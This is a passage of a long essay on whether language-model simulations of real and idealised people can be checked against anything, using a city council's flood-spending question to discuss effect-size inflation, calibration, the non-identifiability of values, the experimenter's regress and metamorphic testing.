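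This is a particular problem for simulations of idealised people, because the council asked for a more consistent Maria. If the model makes everybody more consistent, its simulated Maria may look idealised before she has read any flood studies. The excess rationality in Park's economic games has the same effect. Before crediting the simulated year with any improvement, the council would need to know how consistent both the real Maria and its simulation of present-day Maria were.

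A model's success on one test is a poor guide to its results on others. The model that came closest to the real spread of answers in one personality dataset contradicted itself about 24 per cent of the time in another dataset, where people did so about 8 per cent of the time. Adding personal information had mixed results. On a scale from 0 to 1, a person's survey history and a summary of their self-description cut Gemini's average error by more than 0.04. They seemed to raise Mistral's by a little over 0.01, but unanswered questions leave the direction of that change uncertain. Chidichimo and colleagues set no pass mark and want researchers to choose the tests that their intended use depends on.

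### Experimental effects that are too large

An experiment changes something for one group of people and compares their answers with another group's. Researchers often express the effect as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. A d of 0.5 means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation. (This d is different from the distance used above.)

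Park's participants and their simulations took part in the same five experiments. In the 2024 analysis, the same four experiments produced statistically significant effects in both groups. The correlation between human and simulated effect sizes was 0.98, but this depended heavily on one experiment with a very large effect in both groups. Across the other four, the correlation is about 0.75. In an experiment on power and trust, the effect was 0.33 in people and 2.97 in the simulations.

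In the later analysis, where no human effect exceeds 0.90, the correlation is still 0.92 for simulations based on interviews and survey answers. But the effects in these simulations are too large by a median factor of 4.9, and those in the demographic simulations by 8.2. As with the models of mouse brains, a correlation can't show this kind of error.

A social scientist who relied on such effects to plan a study would recruit too few participants. The number needed to detect an effect of size d is roughly proportional to 1/d², so if the assumed effect were 4.9 times too large, the study would have about 1/24 of the people it required.

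Much larger collections of experiments show the same pattern. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two comparisons, one of 156 studies in psychology and management and one of 70 survey experiments. Human and simulated effects correlated at roughly 0.5 in the first and 0.85 in the second, and language models overestimated effect sizes in both. In the first, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people had shown none.

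Simulations can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as exaggerate its size. One dataset in the Artificial Societies Benchmark asks people to rate a policy argument from 0 to 10 and varies who makes it. Changing the messenger shifted human ratings by 0.52 points on average. The best model's average error was 0.23 points and the worst model's was 1.10, about twice the size of the effect, and some simulated effects went in the wrong direction. Maria distrusts the city's engineers, so a simulation that misjudged how much the messenger matters could go wrong in the first week of her debates.

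### Heuristic validation and statistical calibration

Most researchers who use simulated people first show that a model matches human answers in one setting, then rely on it in a similar setting where they have no human answers. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. It is good enough for exploration, such as choosing which of twenty explanations of flood risk a council should try on real residents. They think it can't support a firm conclusion about people, however well the model did in the first setting.

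A model's training data may have included the studies used to test it, in which case its score overstates how well it will do on new ones. According to one review, only one of 53 studies compared a model with people on new scenarios.

Small errors can also be correlated with whatever the researcher wants to measure. Suppose half the city's residents are homeowners and half are tenants, and the simulation puts every homeowner's figure 5 million too high and every tenant's 5 million too low. The city's average is right, but the difference between the groups is wrong by 10 million. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, yet the estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30 per cent. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 40 per cent of the time.

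Statistical calibration starts from the assumption that the simulation is biased and uses real people to measure by how much. Suppose the council asks 100 randomly chosen residents how much it should spend, and their average is 30 million. It simulates the same 100 residents and gets an average of 42 million, then simulates 10,000 others from the same population and gets 45 million. One common method combines the three averages like this:

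estimate = real average − λ × (simulated average for the 100 − simulated average for the 10,000)

With λ (lambda) set to 1, the estimate is 30 − (42 − 45), or 33 million. The simulation was 12 million too high for the people the council could check, so the method subtracts 12 million from the 45 million. The worse the simulation predicts people's answers, the closer λ should be to zero. At zero, the council uses only the 100 real answers.

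If the 100 residents are a random sample, the model didn't learn from their answers and the samples are large enough, this method gives a trustworthy estimate of the city's average even when the simulation is poor. The simulation's quality affects only how much precision the council gains. So far the gain has been small. In one study, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, and the resulting estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher with enough human data to measure the bias may not need the simulation at all.

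The method corrects an average, so it wouldn't tell the council whether Maria's own simulation is too high or too low. To check hers, the council could write a list of 1,000 questions and put a random 100 of them to both Maria and her simulation. If 70 answers matched, the simulation would probably agree with her on between 61 and 79 per cent of the whole list. This holds even if the model had memorised some of the questions, provided nobody used her 100 answers to adjust the simulation. The estimate applies only to questions on the list, and only to the answers Maria would have given at the time.

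### From Maria as she is to idealised Maria

The council could reasonably use a simulation to predict many of Maria's present opinions, with a known error rate, if it had an interview with her, her earlier survey answers and a test like this. It would have less reason to trust predictions of what she would do. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) argue that matching what people say can't establish what they will do, especially when acting is costly. People typically say they would pay more for something than they actually pay. A simulation that copied Maria's stated figure perfectly would also copy any exaggeration in it.

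To go from the actual Maria to the idealised one, the council has to assume that the simulated year changes the simulated Maria as much as a real year would change the real one:

simulated idealised answer − simulated present answer = real idealised answer − real present answer

Suppose Maria now answers 20 million, and her simulation gives the same answer now but 40 million after the simulated year. If the simulation responds to study and argument as she would, her real answer after the year would also be 40 million. If it exaggerates their effect by a factor of five, her real answer would be only 24 million. If it responds half as strongly as she would, her real answer would be 60 million. The match at 20 million is equally compatible with all three cases.

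The idealising change is therefore like the treatment in an experiment, and simulations have been least reliable at predicting the size of treatment effects. These studies used short online experiments, so the factor of 4.9 is not an estimate of the error for a year of study, which could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

Some evidence comes from people whose later thinking is on record. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the papers of 217 AI researchers and asked language models to reason about each researcher's most recent topic as that researcher would. The models could draw on the researcher's earlier papers about other topics, typically written about two years before. Another language model graded from 1 to 5 how closely the result resembled what the researcher had written.

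Giving the models the researcher's earlier papers lowered their scores, from 3.22 to 3.13 for Llama 3.1 and from 3.41 to 3.33 for Qwen 3. On separate grades for habits of thought, the papers made little difference in most respects, but both models became somewhat better at avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised. Papers by a different researcher made the scores worse, so the models were using something specific to the researcher, but not enough to score higher than they did with no papers.

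A published introduction is polished, and a language model can misjudge whether two people think alike. Still, the task is closer to the council's than a two-week retest is, because it involves predicting what a particular person will later think about something their record doesn't cover. Adding other papers by the same researcher on the new topic raised the scores to 3.44 and 3.59. The council can't do the same for idealised Maria, because she hasn't written anything.

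## Why the idealised person leaves nothing to compare with

Nobody can ask idealised Maria anything, because she doesn't exist. The council might treat this as a practical nuisance that a bigger budget or better statistics could get round. The following argument suggests that it is worse than that:

1. The idealised person never exists, so nobody can observe what she concludes.
2. What the actual person says and does doesn't settle what the idealised person would conclude.
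3. The people who would have to assess a simulated verdict lack the information, calm and time that were meant to make it better than their own.
4. So nobody has an independent standard against which to score the verdict.

A standard for checking the simulation would have to come from watching the idealised person, working out her answer some other way, or recognising the right answer on sight. If these are the only possible sources and none is available, there is nothing to compare the simulation with. This argument is valid, but its premises are less certain.

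### A person nobody can observe

A missing observation matters only if we can't work out from other evidence what it would have shown. Engineers can work out how a new bridge would stand up to a wind that has never blown there, because they have tested the same steel in a laboratory and know how forces add up. If the council had laws connecting Maria as she is with the idealised Maria, it could work out the idealised Maria's answer in a similar way.

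The council could also do without the idealised Maria if it had another way to find the right figure. We can use a clock to test a man who claims to tell the time without a watch. People who believe in objective moral facts think the council's question also has an independent answer, but they disagree about what it is. On idealising subjectivism, the view Carlsmith examines, the question has no independent answer, because Maria's idealised attitudes are what make a policy valuable relative to her.

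### Behaviour, values and ways of choosing

How much can an observer learn about what people want from what they do? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this for programs that watch people act and infer their goals. Many such programs assume that people choose the best action apart from random slips. Real people make mistakes that lean the same way each time, so the program has to infer two hidden things at once. One is the reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation by what the person cares about. The other is the planner, p, which turns those scores into actions and contains all the person's good sense, laziness and bias. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what she would do in each situation:

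p(R) = π

The observer sees π and wants R, much like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 50 and wants to know the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, so a shortage of data can't be the problem. Even then, every possible reward function R fits, because the person's planner could be one that ignores R and always produces π. In statistical terms, a person's values are not identifiable from her behaviour alone, meaning that no amount of behavioural data would determine them uniquely.

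Programs of this kind have other, less serious gaps. Doubling every score in R doesn't change Maria's choices, but it doesn't change the order of her preferences either. If her choices in one setting fit several sets of values, watching her in other settings can distinguish between them, but not when she may be choosing badly.

The possible loss is large. Regret, in this work, is the gap between the best result an AI could have achieved by the person's real values and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. If the largest possible regret were 1 billion, then whatever the AI did, its regret would be at least 500 million by some set of values that Maria's behaviour couldn't rule out.

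Scientists face a milder version of this problem all the time, since many theories fit any set of data, and they usually deal with it by preferring the simpler ones. The surprising result in the paper is that simplicity doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. By this measure, three absurd accounts of Maria are about as simple as any account can be:

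- She values nothing at all and just behaves as she does.
- She values doing exactly what she does at every moment, and chooses perfectly.
- She hates doing exactly what she does at every moment, and always picks what she hates most.

Each of these absurd accounts needs a record of Maria's behaviour and a line or two of code. A believable account must reproduce the same behaviour and also specify where she goes wrong and by how much. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an account's starting probability, so an account 20 bits longer than an absurd one starts out about a million times less likely. Watching Maria will never change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

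We also can't use simplicity to tell a believable Maria from her opposite. If we reverse the sign of both her values and her planner, the two changes cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. The new Maria wants to harm future people but always helps them by mistake, and the program that describes her is almost the same length as the original.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right account of Maria takes a single symbol. The results hold for languages in which a few basic operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that believable accounts are long. They point to how much detail our judgements of irrationality contain. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for things. An account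 that treats this as a bias has to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture seems plausible, but the mirror image doesn't depend on it, because a believable account and its reversal are about the same length whether or not they are long.

### A bias to remove or a value to keep

Maria's present answer is 20 million, and the flood would do damage worth 1 billion. In effect, she gives harm in 200 years one-fiftieth of the weight she would give it today. Let v be the weight her values give to that harm, and b the factor by which her way of choosing distorts it. The council can observe only the product:

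v × b = 1/50

Without the distortion, she would spend up to 1 billion × v. Here are four accounts of her that fit:

| Account of Maria | v | b | Her answer without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares less about people the later they live | 1/50 | 1 | 20 million |
| She cares about them all equally but can't picture the year 2226 | 1 | 1/50 | 1 billion |
| Some of each | 1/5 | 1/10 | 200 million |
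| She hardly cares about them, but last winter's flood frightened her | 1/500 | 10 | 2 million |

The accounts agree on her present answer but differ by a factor of 500 on what she would say without the bias. The council could also ask her about floods in 50 and 100 years, but it would only get more products to split.

It could ask Maria outright whether her neglect of distant generations is a mistake. Her reply would surely be worth something, but it would come from the way of thinking that is in doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

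People nevertheless distinguish each other's wishes from each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. If Maria arrives at work soaked, her colleagues conclude that she forgot her umbrella, not that she wanted to be wet. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as choosing sensibly. Observation alone doesn't supply these assumptions, but the paper ends hopefully because a program might need only a few of them to infer the rest from data. People share the assumptions about umbrellas so widely that nobody notices them. For distant generations, the council would have to assume either that harm counts the same whenever it happens or that it doesn't, which is the question it wanted Maria to answer.

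The result has a limit that matters for the council. A complete policy covers every situation a person could be in, including the morning after a year of study. An observer who knew Maria's whole policy would know what she would say that morning without having to separate her values from her mistakes. The observer would need to separate them for the parts of the idealising change that no situation would bring about, such as removing a bias she would keep however long she studied.

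In practice, nobody knows her whole policy, and the part people can see may not help much with the council's question. *CEV*, a blog post on whether people's wishes would agree once an AI had extrapolated them, points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may be equally polite in daily life. Their ideologies show more in how they vote, and most in what they would do with complete power. How Maria treats her neighbours is therefore weak evidence about what she would want for people two centuries away.

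### The rational person inside

Some economists already try to correct people's preferences for bias. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have preferred if she had reasoned properly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this practice.

One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug and named a price for selling it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the gap, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

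Maria may be inconsistent in the same way. Suppose she says 12 million when the council asks how much it should spend on a new barrier, but 27 million when it asks how much it would have to save to justify removing an existing barrier that does the same job. The council wants a more consistent Maria, who would give a single figure, but that figure could be 12 million, 27 million or anything in between.

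Infante and colleagues argue that economists who purify preferences rely on a model of a perfectly rational person with settled preferences inside a shell of ordinary human psychology. They call this person the inner rational agent and object that nobody has given it a psychology of its own. Economists explain mistakes by how the mind works but treat correct choices as needing no explanation. Identifying the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking doesn't help much, because such thinking may have evolved to assist faster, older processes when they get stuck, and there is no obvious reason why it should have a complete set of preferences.

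They also discuss Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is displayed more prominently. Suppose he had unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, but was otherwise the same man. Knowing everything about the cake and the fruit may not give him a reason to rank one above the other. If it doesn't, he never had a hidden preference to uncover. If Maria is like Joe on the question of distant generations, and a program returns exactly 40 million, at least part of that answer is made up.

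In other cases, purification works well. Some energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often don't pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers are making a mistake, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. Arbital gives a simpler example, in which a friend asks for orange juice but the fridge contains only lemonade. Bringing the lemonade is a small extrapolation of what the friend wants, and it requires no theory of values. Carlsmith suspects that idealising subjectivism gets some of its appeal from cases like these, where a person knows what they want but is wrong about how to get it.

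Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality explains what purification is for without assuming that anyone has a rational agent inside them. This seems a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology. But Maria can make her attitudes fit together by raising her lower figure or lowering her higher one, so the council still doesn't know which figure is hers.

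### Full information about every possible life

Philosophers have had a related argument about what makes a life go well. According to full-information accounts, something is good for a person, roughly, if she would choose it for herself once she completely understood her situation and the lives open to her, in imagination as well as intellectually (Norlin 1995, reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati). Peter Railton added that the fully informed person should say what she would want her actual self to want. Otherwise, the account might recommend things that only a fully informed person could enjoy.

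David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single person could understand all these lives in the way the accounts require. Some lives depend on not knowing about others. A woman who has spent her whole life in one valley, and has never thought of leaving, sees it in a way that someone who remembers forty years in Tokyo can't. Erasing the informed person's memory after each life and returning all the memories at the end doesn't remove the difficulty, because the person who then compares the lives is no longer the woman who knew only the valley. The order of the lives matters too, since a first flood can happen only once, and a bad winter is different after ten dry ones than after ten floods. If Maria's answer depends on whether she imagines life in the poorest street before or after life on the hill, "Maria with full information" describes at least two people.

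A defender can reply that a useful account needn't rank every pair of lives. "Bald" is a useful word although nobody can say how many hairs it allows. Similarly, full information might show that one life is much better for Maria than another while leaving many close calls unsettled. This is a good reply for someone who wants to know what "good for Maria" means, but it is less useful to a council that has to score a simulation, because a figure that falls among the unsettled cases is neither right nor wrong.

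Rosati also asked why an actual person should accept her fully informed self's judgement. In the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) summarises one of Rosati's arguments as being that full-information accounts can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with her current motives, and people also have ideals that conflict with their motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals belong among her motives. If Maria is impatient and wishes she were not, the wish goes into the model along with the impatience. The model is then complete, but it still needs a rule for deciding which of the two takes priority. Carlsmith raises the same difficulty, asking why a desire about one's desires should automatically take priority over the others.

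Rosati's case relies partly on internalism, the view that something can be good for a person in itself only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examined her five arguments for this view and concluded that none succeeds. However, this doesn't help defenders of full-information accounts much. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), a critical discussion of these accounts, Loeb calls the appeal of linking a person's good to her motivations undeniable, partly because the link helps explain why she should take an interest in her own good. If a policy could be good for Maria even though no version of her could care about it, the council would have less reason to simulate her.

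### Which idealised Maria?

Carlsmith's objection comes before any question about data. He imagines a robot that makes paperclips and stores its goal in a known place in its program. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and then look there to check that the goal had not changed. Humans have no stored goal to check, only a tangle of feelings, habits and principles that idealisation is supposed to turn into something definite. Nobody can check that the process preserved Maria's values, because on this view her true values are whatever the process produces.

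Someone therefore has to say which process counts, since a blow to the head could also give Maria definite values. Giving her full information is an obvious choice, but it would make her mind nothing like the one she has. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and can explain why only through a vague comparison with abstract jazz. Carlsmith also doubts that full information would be enough. If facts don't settle how Maria should weigh a flooded home against a leaking school roof now, it isn't clear why a complete set of facts would.

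The process could instead be the one Maria prefers. But she may not have a settled preference, or she may prefer a process that locks in her present mistakes. Carlsmith adds that her choice might vary with the weather or with what she had for breakfast.

The remaining option is to use the process she would prefer once idealised. This is circular and far too easy to satisfy. His example is a novel with no false statements that reliably turns altruists into egoists. After reading it, Maria would say that it had opened her eyes and that any proper year of study should include it. A victim of brainwashing might say much the same. Even if a woman told the council that she was Maria after ideal reflection, the council would not know whether to score the program against her.

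Defenders of idealisation can hope that these choices matter little. All reasonable processes may end in nearly the same place, or at least their results may have much in common. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that many of his idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. Coherent extrapolated volition also relies on agreement, since its AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes coincide. According to Arbital, if people appeared to agree on nothing, the right conclusion would be that someone had defined extrapolation badly.

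This defence works better for modest verdicts than for precise ones. Suppose ten reasonable processes give ten figures for Maria, from 5 million to 400 million. The council could say with some confidence that she would want it to spend at least 5 million. That is worth knowing if the alternative is to spend nothing, but it doesn't support the figure of 40 million. Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as possible advisers, whom he can listen to as much or as little as he chooses, rather than as a standard he has to meet.

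### The experimenter's regress

Nobody can observe or work out the right figure for Maria, and the council has no rules for recognising it. Such rules would help, because people can often check answers they couldn't have found themselves. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check and perhaps an hour to solve, because the rules define exactly what a correct solution looks like.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, described a similar difficulty in physics, which he called the experimenter's regress. In 1969, Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's apparatus was picking up something else or theirs wasn't sensitive enough. Whether a good detector should find anything depended on whether waves that strong were reaching the Earth. So the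 physicists had to know whether the waves were there to tell which detectors were good, but they needed a good detector to find out.

The regress doesn't always arise. Collins also studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, and they could easily tell when they had succeeded because a working one could vaporise concrete. A simulation of Maria as she is now is more like the laser, since she can say whether it answers as she does. Simulating idealised Maria is more like using Weber's bars, because the council needs a good simulation to learn what she would conclude, but would need to know her conclusion to tell whether the simulation was good.

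People in this position judge the program by whether they like its result. A councillor who thinks that harm counts the same whenever it happens will suspect a fault if the program returns 3 million, and one who thinks the city should look after its schools first will suspect a fault if it returns 900 million. Either may be right, but neither has tested the program, because they are relying on the kind of opinion that the year of study was supposed to correct.

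One participant in the discussion under *CEV* says of extrapolation in general that the AI might get a person's idealised mind wrong, but the likelier problem is that people couldn't tell whether it had. The participant suggests restricting the AI to what a group's current mind and its idealised mind both want. This would give actual people some protection against a bad simulation, but it would also discard the idealised verdict whenever that verdict differed from their present views, and the council ordered a simulation for those cases.

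Collins's critics have replied that scientists escape the regress by calibration, which means feeding an instrument a signal they already understand and checking that it responds correctly. Weber's rivals did this by sending electrical pulses into their bars. Collins answered that this assumes a pulse affects a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave. Calibrating a simulation on Maria's present opinions similarly assumes that a program which reproduces what she thinks now will also get the effect of the year right.

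In physics, the regress ended in 2015, when two much larger detectors, one in Louisiana and one in Washington State, picked up almost the same signal within a hundredth of a second of each other. The signal had the shape that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts for two black holes colliding, and that theory didn't come from the detectors. Nobody has a comparably detailed theory of what Maria would think after a year of study, let alone a thousand. The regress is a good reason to distrust a verdict supported only by its own plausibility, but it doesn't prove that nobody could find better evidence.

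### People who do become better informed

An obvious objection is that people study things, calm down and change their minds every day, and anyone can ask them what they think before and after. Researchers have done this with groups of citizens who meet to discuss public questions.

The council could do this too. Suppose it pays 100 randomly chosen residents to spend a year on the flood studies, and has the program simulate the same year for each of them, starting from interviews recorded beforehand. The residents begin with an average figure of 20 million. The simulations finish at an average of 40 million, but the real residents finish at 24 million. The program has exaggerated the effect of study by a factor of five, and the council can tell this without knowing how much anyone ought to spend on floods.

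When the idealising change can really happen to people, as a year of study can, it is possible to observe the result. Maria hasn't had her year of study, but her neighbours are people like her, so the results of those who have are evidence about her. If the council wants to know only what she would say after that particular year, it doesn't need to separate her values from her biases. For a modest change like this, the council mainly lacks the time and money to check.

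Even with that concession, a program that gets the residents' average right can still be wrong about Maria, as with statistical calibration. The council could check whether the program predicted which residents moved and how far, but it would have Maria's own result only if she took the year off, and then it wouldn't need the simulation.

A comparison of before and after also shows that people changed, but not that they improved. The residents' figures may have risen by 4 million because they learned what a flood does to a family, or because they spent a year with lecturers who care a great deal about floods and gradually adopted their priorities. The council sees only the total change, just as it saw only the product of Maria's values and her biases. The total is the right thing to compare with the simulation if the council wanted to know what that year would do to Maria. But if it wanted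 a Maria with better judgement, it has to decide which part of the change to count, and it can't work that out from the residents' figures.

The evidence also runs out as the period of reflection gets longer. Suppose the residents' average rises by 4 million in the first year. If each later year adds half as much as the year before, the average will settle at 28 million. If every year adds 4 million, it will pass 4 billion within a thousand years, four times the damage the flood would do. Observing the residents for a second year would distinguish these patterns, because the average would then be either 26 or 28 million. But it couldn't rule out that the residents would read something in year 300 that changed their minds completely.

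## Tests that do not need the right answer

If a calculator gives different answers for 7 × 8 and 8 × 7, even someone who doesn't know the product can tell that at least one answer is wrong. The council can look for faults in its simulation of Maria in much the same way, without knowing what the idealised Maria would say. Most of these tests can show that a simulation is wrong, but a simulation that passes them may still be wrong.

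### Why a convincing report proves little

The program will probably deliver its 40 million with a report explaining how Maria reached that figure. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging such a report by whether it sounds like the work of a thoughtful person, as councillors will be tempted to do. It defines the fluency fallacy as people's failure to tell valid decisions by simulated people from invalid ones when both come with a fluent explanation. The idea builds on psychology research suggesting that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth.

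One proposed index measures whether explanations mislead readers about which decisions are valid. Readers rate how plausible each decision in a set seems, and researchers who know which decisions are valid work out how often a valid one gets a higher rating than an invalid one. The index is 1 minus that share. If readers rate the valid decision higher in 60 of 100 pairs, the index is 0.4. At 0.5 their ratings are no better than chance, and above 0.5 the explanations are misleading them.

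This is only a proposal, and Taillandier and colleagues report no measurements. The council couldn't apply the index to the flood verdict, because nobody knows whether that verdict is valid, but it could test its own readers. An engineer could take 20 simulated reports, replace the conclusion in ten of them with a figure that doesn't follow from the simulated reasoning, and have a language model write a smooth justification for each. If the councillors couldn't pick out the ten altered reports, their approval of Maria's report would be weak evidence that its conclusion is valid.

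Taillandier and colleagues expect the fallacy to be worst when a question is complex and feedback is slow, when conversations are long, and when no physical or accounting rule limits what a simulated person can claim. A year of simulated debate about floods 200 years from now meets all three conditions.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring the text of a simulated discussion can fail to show whether the participants responded to each other. Language models played Korean citizens discussing public policy in groups of six, and two other language models scored the discussions. In a control condition, each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier contributions, so none could respond to the others. These monologues scored at least as high as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. The judges were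 mostly programs, and human readers might do better.

Showing evaluators only the figures and actions, not the prose, stops good writing from swaying them, but they still need something to check the figures against.

### Required relations between answers

In software engineering, an oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is right, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs that have no oracle, or whose oracle is too hard to use in practice. Such programs are common, since people often write a program because they don't know the answer.

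In 1998, T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed a way round the problem called metamorphic testing. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains, the tester stops asking what the correct output is and asks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For a program f and two inputs x₁ and x₂, the test has this form:

if x₁ and x₂ are related in way R, then f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related in way S

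The sine of an angle always equals the sine of 180 degrees minus that angle. If a program returns 0.59 for 36 degrees and 0.61 for 144 degrees, at least one figure is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing which. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of metamorphic testing, calls such relations necessary conditions. Any program that breaks one has a fault, but a program can have faults and still satisfy it.

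The method comes from software engineering, but researchers have already proposed similar checks for simulated people. Taillandier and colleagues want behaviour to stay stable when someone rephrases the instructions. They also want researchers to change one thing at a time, such as a price, and see whether decisions move in the direction that theory predicts. For idealised Maria, the council might require the following:

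- Rewording the question without changing its meaning makes no difference to her figure.
- If two arguments are equally good, it doesn't matter which she reads first.
- In a city of 400,000 households, 100 per household and 40 million in total are the same answer.
- Reading an article about pasta doesn't change her opinion about floods.
- If the expected damage doubles and nothing else changes, she doesn't offer less.

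The simulation may return a range of opinions, so engineers would have to compare many runs under each condition. They would also have to defend their list of rules. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that testers usually guess such rules or gather them from data or from crowds, so the rules may be wrong. The paper deals with mathematical optimisation, where people can prove that a rule must hold, but nobody can do that for Maria. The rule about households is arithmetic, but the rule about order relies on someone to say which arguments are equally good. People may disagree about that, so if the simulation breaks the rule, the fault may lie in the rule.

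Such tests can miss many errors and raise many false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using tasks with known answers so that they could check which errors the tests caught. On average, the models broke a relation in 18 per cent of tests. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37 per cent of tests, and in nearly three-quarters of those the relation still held, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. When the researchers inspected 967 violations by hand, only 62 per cent were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little.

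Those models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but this kind of test will miss any mistake a program makes consistently, however good it is otherwise. If the simulation doubled all of Maria's figures, rewording the question would still make no difference, and worse floods would still never lead her to offer less. A program that ignored every argument and always returned 40 million would also pass most of the tests on the list. Most models in the Artificial Societies Benchmark already ignore rewording completely, so passing that test is little evidence that a simulated year improved anyone's judgement.

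### Testing the change that the question asks about

The council therefore also needs relations that require the answer to change. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of this kind for simulators of business processes, such as loan applications and factory production. The simulators were written by language models but didn't model anyone's opinions.

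In one set of loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program reproduced these records perfectly by ignoring the recorded times and assuming one day for everybody. When a user asked what would have happened if an applicant had finished in one second, the program still allowed a full day. A simulation of Maria could fail in the same way, by matching all her present opinions but never changing them in response to anything she reads.

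The researchers' software, Vouch, checks that a program reproduces the relevant history and then tests it on the kind of change the user asks about. In the loan example, it adds an hour to another applicant's form and checks that this applicant's later results change and that nothing earlier does. The 62 programs written by Claude models gave 277 wrong answers. Checking them against history missed 207 of these, and Vouch missed 5. General tests that didn't target the requested change missed 205, barely better than the history check. Vouch also rejected 430 of the 6,075 correct answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from one of the three systems that generated the programs, and most of the wrong answers involved probabilities that had never varied in the records.

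The council could copy the idea by having engineers tell Maria, halfway through the simulated year, that a new design has halved the cost of a barrier. Her later opinions about barriers should reflect this, while her memories of last winter should stay the same. If the news doesn't change anything she says about barriers, the program probably isn't using what she is told.

Abdul-Muumin and colleagues could derive their tests from the written rules for each process, but there are no such rules for how a year of study changes a person. Even in their own setting, when they changed the rules by adding one worker to a team, every program failed to reproduce the new records and Vouch approved no answers. Tests like these can show that simulated Maria ignores evidence or responds in the wrong direction, but the council can't use them to determine how large her response should be.

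### Predicting how people have already changed

The council can learn the size of the response from real people without waiting a year for 100 residents to study floods. It can compare the simulation's predictions with changes of mind already on record. This test suits simulated people particularly well, and two groups tried it in 2026.

Both used deliberative polls, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A representative sample of the public answers some questions, studies balanced material, discusses it and then answers the questions again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. This is a modest version of what the council wants from Maria.

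Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used a 2019 poll of 526 American voters called America in One Room. They gave five language models each participant's party, age, income and ten other details, and asked the same questions before and after the model read a balanced briefing. The clearest differences concerned five statements about the other party's supporters, which people rated from 0 to 10. In this table, a positive number means that hostility increased:

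| Participants | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

GPT-5.1 simulated a change in the wrong direction, three models exaggerated the real change by a factor of five to seven, and DeepSeek simulated almost no change. A forecast that nobody would change their mind would have missed the real average by only 0.21, a smaller error than any of the five models made. The test should therefore include that forecast as a baseline.

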